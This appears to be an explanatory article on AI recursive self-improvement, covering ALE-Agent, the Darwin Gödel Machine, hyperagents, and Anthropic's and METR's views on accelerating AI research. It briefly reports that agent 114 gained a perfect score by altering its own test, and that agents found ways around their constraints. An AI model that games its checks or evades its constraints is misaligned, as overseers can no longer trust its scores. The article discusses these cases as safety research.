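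By December 2025, ALE-Agent had begun summarising the results of earlier attempts as written lessons, which it used when generating new programs. It also used newer foundation models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. On 14 December it won AHC058, a four-hour contest with 804 human participants. Sakana AI reports that the agent made 4,773 model calls and cost about $1,300, including about $1,000 in model fees. Sakana AI thinks the written lessons were important, but has not established how much each change contributed. The change of models alone may account for much of the progress since May.

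The problem in AHC058 involved machines that produce apples, machines that build those machines, and further levels above them. A program had to decide which machines to upgrade, and when, over 500 steps. ALE-Agent's program first built a plan greedily, taking whichever step looked best at each point. A simple greedy method would undervalue a machine that isn't running yet, even if it will be important later. The program avoided this with a rule called "virtual power", which values such machines as though they were already useful.

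It then improved the plan with simulated annealing. Some changes were small, such as swapping two steps, while others rebuilt a large part of the plan with the greedy method. According to Sakana AI's analysis, the large changes contributed significantly to the final score.

Yoichi Iwata, who oversees the contests at AtCoder and is one of the authors of ALE-Bench, explained why. The central decision was which series of machines to invest in, and changing a plan one step at a time rarely leads from one good choice to another. The organisers had expected participants to compare many overall plans first and then refine the most promising. ALE-Agent could instead switch between overall plans while refining. Iwata said its earlier solutions had stayed within what the organisers expected, but this one went further. The runner-up, a human competitor called yosupo, also used large changes. Iwata attributed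 ALE-Agent's advantage to the varied greedy method it used to rebuild the plan.

Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, had expected language models to struggle with it because a good greedy method seemed to require insight from experiments. The result stunned him, and he called the annealing method clever and unanticipated. But he did not find the expected insight in ALE-Agent's logs, and he noted that humans still did better on the greedy part. He thought the agent made up for this with an overwhelming number of attempts.

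One win is also weak evidence of consistency. After AHC058, ALE-Agent's rating was 2592, which corresponded to 66th place among active users. That may overstate its typical performance, because AtCoder's rating system rewards exceptional results without penalising poor ones. Imajuku and colleagues had warned about this before the win. In their tests, OpenAI's o4-mini rated in the top 11.8% of users, but its average performance was only in the top 22.3%.

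### What happened in 2026

In July 2025, an OpenAI model competed in a ten-hour heuristic contest at the World Tour Finals, AtCoder's most prestigious event. *Exhausted man defeats AI model in world coding championship* (Edwards, 2025) reports that the programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, narrowly beat the model, which came second, ahead of the other 11 human finalists.

A year later, OpenAI won easily, even though the organisers had chosen a heuristic problem meant to favour people, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). Psyho guessed that humans would have needed at least a few more days to match the AI's score. OpenAI also won the algorithm division, where problems have exact solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) quotes an OpenAI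 researcher who described the system used in that division as a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small harness to let it use more computing power. Strong models may therefore need less of the specialised advice and search that Sakana AI built into ALE-Agent, though OpenAI's harness may also have relied on very many attempts.

Sakana AI's *ALE-Bench Leaderboard*, updated in March 2026, compares foundation models using a simple loop of repeated refinement. Whether a model can write a valid program no longer distinguishes the best models, since the top ones in Stanford AIMS Lab's *ALE-Bench* data on 102 models had all or nearly all of their programs accepted. The contest ranking is more informative because it depends on the quality of the answers.

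ALE-Agent may have few chances to repeat its win. AtCoder's *Survey on Participation Divisions for Long-Term AHCs* (2026) proposed restricting short contests, the kind ALE-Agent won, to people working almost entirely without generative AI. Long contests would have a separate division for people who use AI, but only with generally available services. The proposal lists ALE-Agent as an example of a tool that would be banned even in that division.

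## Do these systems amount to recursive self-improvement?

All three systems use foundation models to improve code, but only the Darwin Gödel Machine works on the code that makes the improvements.

| System | What it can change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own prompts, tools and workflow | Its foundation models, the diagnosis step, the search rules and the tests |
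| ShinkaEvolve | Part of a program that the user supplies | Its own code, its foundation models and the scoring script |
| ALE-Agent | Its contest program and its written lessons | Its own code, its foundation models and the contest's scoring |

ShinkaEvolve and ALE-Agent learn something about how to search. ShinkaEvolve works out which models make useful edits, and both systems write advice for later attempts. But people designed these procedures, and neither system can rewrite them.

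*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides self-improving agents into those that update the foundation model and those that update the scaffold. Updating the scaffold is usually faster and easier to undo, but training the model can produce gains across many kinds of task.

Sakana AI has also worked on training methods. In a 2024 project called LLM-Squared, a language model invented a new algorithm for training language models, and ShinkaEvolve's load-balancing rule is also training code. Both methods were used to train other, smaller models, so the models that proposed them did not improve.

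### How recursive is the Darwin Gödel Machine?

The Darwin Gödel Machine is arguably recursive, because an agent that programs better should also edit itself better. The results partly support this, since the system did worse when the starting agent made every edit.

The argument against calling this recursive self-improvement is that the agent controls only part of the process. However well the agent implements a proposed change, the quality of the proposals depends on a fixed diagnosis step that uses o1.

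The answer also depends on the definition. Sakana AI (2026) reports that Schmidhuber, at a symposium in October 2026, described recursive self-improvement as improving how one learns, then how one improves that, and so on. The Darwin Gödel Machine takes one step in this series. None of the three systems meets the stricter test in Sakana AI's own roadmap, in which agents write and verify the code of their underlying foundation models.

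Two later projects tried to fix specific weaknesses. One changed how the system decides which agents are promising, and the other let agents rewrite the improvement procedure.

### Judging agents by their descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine is based on the assumption that high-scoring agents are good starting points for further improvement. Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2026) found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that this is often wrong. A high-scoring agent's descendants may never improve, while a weaker agent's descendants may keep improving for a long time.

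They define an agent's "clade-metaproductivity" as the score one should expect from the best agent in its clade by the end of the run. A clade is an agent together with all its descendants. Nobody can know this value in advance, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates it:

estimate = tests passed by the whole clade / tests attempted by the whole clade

Suppose agent A passes 20 of 60 tests and its two children pass 34 and 36. A's clade, meaning A and its children, has passed 90 of 180, so A's estimate is 0.50. Agent B passes 27 of 60, but its two children pass only 24 each, so B's estimate is 0.42. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would favour A because its estimate is higher, while the Darwin Gödel Machine would favour B because B itself has the higher score and the same number of children.

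To choose a parent, it draws a random value for each agent from a range around the agent's estimate and picks the agent with the highest value. The range is wide when an agent's clade has had few tests, so that agent can still be chosen. The system also decides at each step whether to create a new agent or run one more test on an existing one, which lets it stop testing an agent that keeps failing.

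Wang and colleagues tested how well each system's estimate of an agent's potential correlated with the best score among its descendants. To keep the comparison fair, they removed the branch containing the best descendant from the clade estimate. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was 0.78 for the Huxley-Gödel Machine and 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, with more weight given to agents with more test results. Without that weighting, the gap narrows on SWE-bench, to 0.51 against 0.41, but widens on Polyglot, to 0.87 against 0.36. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's estimate has an advantage only once an agent has children, because until then it is just the agent's own score.

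They then gave each method 800 tests and the same starting agent:

| Method | SWE-bench sample | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The difference on SWE-bench is only two tasks out of 60. The time saving is much larger, but every method ran the same number of tests, so much of it probably comes from running tests and edits in parallel rather than choosing better parents.

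Wang and colleagues also proved that a system with the true clade values could make the same decisions as the original Gödel machine if only the final agent matters, tests are repeatable, proofs use no resources and every self-modification uses the same amount. The real system has only estimates of those values, so the Gödel machine's guarantee does not apply to it.

People found the better selection rule. The Darwin Gödel Machine could not have found it, because its agents cannot edit that part of the code.

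### Letting agents rewrite the improvement procedure

Jenny Zhang, who led the work on the Darwin Gödel Machine, developed a more recursive version with Clune and researchers at Meta. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines a task agent and a meta agent in one editable program. The meta agent edits the program, including its own code. It receives the code, earlier results and the number of iterations left, then decides what to change, which replaces the Darwin Gödel Machine's fixed diagnosis step.

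On Polyglot, hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, roughly matching the original system's rise from 14.2% to 30.7%. The researchers expected a bigger advantage on tasks where doing the task well doesn't help an agent edit code. They tried predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers, and designing rewards to train a simulated four-legged robot. These are the median scores from five runs, on tasks that the agents had not seen:

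| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.000 | 0.116 |
| Full hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The zeros for paper decisions exaggerate the improvement. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, while random guessing would get about half of these decisions right, so much of the rise to 0.710 may come from fixing the format. The most informative comparison is with the version that people had adapted by hand. Hyperagents did about as well without that human work, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant.

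A further experiment tested whether the meta agents' improvements carried over to a new task. Zhang and colleagues took the meta agents from the paper and robot tasks, froze them to prevent further improvement, and had them build agents to grade solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. After 50 iterations, the best resulting graders had a median score of 0.630, while the original meta agent's graders scored zero. Transferring the meta agent without its task agent gave a score of 0.620. Meta agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine produced no improvement.

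The transferred agents had built tools to track performance across generations and a memory for recording what had worked. In one memory entry, an agent noted that a recent change had made the paper reviewer accept almost everything, and planned a correction. ALE-Agent also writes down lessons, but here the system had invented the procedure itself.

This is the best evidence so far that such a system can improve its own ability to improve. The evidence that these gains build on each other is much weaker. The researchers let the meta agents keep changing for 200 iterations. Those with earlier experience had a head start, but they finished at 0.640, compared with 0.610 for those starting from scratch, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

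In the main experiments, hyperagents still could not change their foundation models, the way the system chose parents or the way it scored agents. The researchers have begun to let them modify parent selection. They kept the scoring fixed partly for safety. Agent 114 is an example of the risk, since it got a perfect score by changing a part of its own test that lay in editable code.

### Sakana AI's plans

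Sakana AI set out a four-phase plan when it opened its RSI Lab in June 2026. It first wants to build models designed for agents, then use them to run an AI Scientist, a system that carries out research from idea to finished paper. In the third phase, agents would improve the foundation models they run on. The last phase is wide access. Sakana AI believes it can do this with modest computing power, and that the methods could spread beyond the two countries now competing on scale. Its stated goal is to make self-improvement a public good.

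As evidence for this approach, the company says ALE-Agent won its contest by learning from failures, "not by burning more inference" (computing power spent on running models). This contradicts its earlier report on the contest, in which Sakana AI credited more model calls as well as expert knowledge and written lessons, and named reducing the reliance on heavy model use as a future goal. The lab's launch announcement itself mentions "massive inference-time scaling" in describing ALE-Agent.

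The low cost of ALE-Agent's win, about $1,300, is a better argument, but that figure excludes what OpenAI and Google had already spent to train GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

Sakana AI now plans to train a language model from scratch. At the October symposium, its chief scientist, Takuya Akiba, announced a series provisionally named Sakana Sawara. The first model, a small one, should come out in spring 2027 if all goes well. David Ha, the company's chief executive, said the plan was to refine its models in a self-improvement loop run by the AI Scientist. With its own model, Sakana AI could include pretraining in that loop, which it can't do with models from OpenAI or Google.

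Ha argues that intelligence comes from constraints. He described an experiment in which limits on a simulated robot's size and energy use produced a small robot that walked like an insect. Without limits, the search produced a giant robot with no brain that fell towards the goal. The example shows that constraints can rule out silly solutions to a badly chosen objective, but it is little evidence of whether a lab with a small computing budget can keep up with one that has a large budget.

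Schmidhuber joined as chief scientific advisor in September 2026 and will help guide the RSI Lab. In Sakana AI's *The Next Frontier* (2026), he says the future lies in AI that acts in the physical world using world models, which predict the consequences of actions. Sakana AI accordingly lists world models alongside language models in the lab's research programme.

Llion Jones, the chief technology officer and a co-inventor of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, is less sure that improving current systems is enough. That month, Sakana AI (2026) introduced its Frontier Intelligence Group, which looks for alternatives to current systems. The group regards self-improvement as a natural way to look for the next breakthrough, but thinks it may come from somewhere else. A new approach may also do worse at first, as neural networks did for decades. This is a problem for self-improving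 systems that judge ideas by benchmark scores, and an archive helps only if it keeps a poor early version long enough for later versions to improve on it.

### Anthropic's warning

In the month the RSI Lab launched, Anthropic warned that AI might become able to design and train its own successor sooner than most institutions are prepared for. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this has not happened and is not inevitable, but reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase in May 2026. Engineers were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

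Claude did especially well when someone else had set the goal. In one test, Anthropic's Claude models had to make the training code for a small AI model run faster. The average speed-up rose from about 3x in May 2025 to about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

Choosing what to do next was harder. Anthropic took 129 moments at which its researchers had gone off course and asked its best model for a next step. A version of Claude, acting as judge, rated the model's suggestion better 64% of the time. In a separate set of moments where the researcher had chosen well, the judge rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

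Anthropic thinks it would be good for the world to be able to slow or pause the most advanced AI development. It expects it would join a pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Such a pause would require well-funded labs in several countries to agree on what starts it, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic says that a pause by one lab alone would mostly change which lab leads.

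Some researchers were sceptical. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech accused large AI companies of joining a "hype train". The article also notes that the warning came days after Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public.

METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, later examined Anthropic's internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate from 1.9 to 1.4 times the earlier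 rate.

Outsiders cannot fully check this conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but says they may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

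### Do the gains compound?

A lab could double its speed once and stay at that speed, so faster progress does not necessarily keep accelerating. Gains compound only if each improvement speeds up the search for the next one enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding improvements once the easiest have been found.

Anthropic points to Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that have not sped up limit how much faster the whole can go. If AI makes 80% of the work ten times faster and the other 20% takes as long as before, the job takes 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28 of the original time, so it goes about 3.6 times faster. Even if the AI's share took no time, the job would go only five times faster. Anthropic already has this problem, because people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. The limit rises if AI takes over the remaining work too, which is why its judgement about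 what to try matters so much.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR observed no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR's main estimate compares two periods, so it cannot by itself show whether the acceleration will compound. Still, the estimate concerns the development of leading models, while the Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors have improved only scaffolds on fixed sets of tasks.

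### Does compute set the limit?

Anthropic expects that if AI could fully develop its successors, the pace of development would depend on the supply of computing power and on how quickly AI found more efficient methods. Sakana AI is betting on more efficient methods. The Decoder's *Sakana AI bets AI that improves itself can break the compute arms race* calls this bet plausible but unproven, and Riethmüller, in *AIs that program themselves*, doubts that such methods can offset the advantage of very large data centres.

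The Huxley-Gödel Machine's results give a rough idea of how much the underlying model matters. On SWE-bench Lite tasks that the system had not seen, self-improvement raised the score with GPT-5 mini from 34.8% to 40.1%. Replacing GPT-5 mini with the larger GPT-5 in the finished scaffold raised the score to 48.8%, a larger gain than self-improvement had produced.

A lab with more computing power can also use any efficient method that Sakana AI publishes. Such methods could help smaller countries build systems good enough for their own needs, even if they remain as far behind the largest labs as before.

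### Would wider access be safer?

Sakana AI sees wide access as a way to keep self-improvement from becoming a winner-take-all asset. Anthropic worries that a slowdown could let the least cautious developers catch up, and notes that training runs are already far easier to hide than missile silos. If Sakana AI got self-improvement to work on modest hardware, the slowdown Anthropic proposes would be more difficult, because many more organisations would have to join any agreement and each would be harder to monitor.

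The RSI Lab promises to publish openly, including negative results, and to build verifiable safeguards into its systems from the start. It lists failures it has seen, such as changes that pass benchmarks but fail in use and agents that find ways around their constraints. Its launch announcement does not say what the safeguards are or what result would make the lab stop. Anthropic's safety policy does have a threshold for progress that AI has dramatically accelerated. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, the company said it had met that threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

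Openness helps oversight. Outsiders can study how agent 114 cheated because the researchers published its code changes, but they cannot see most of the evidence behind METR's estimate. Publishing a working self-improvement method also gives it to people who may run it without safeguards. A lab could publish its failures and tests while withholding its most capable methods, although that would conflict with Sakana AI's aim of spreading those methods widely.
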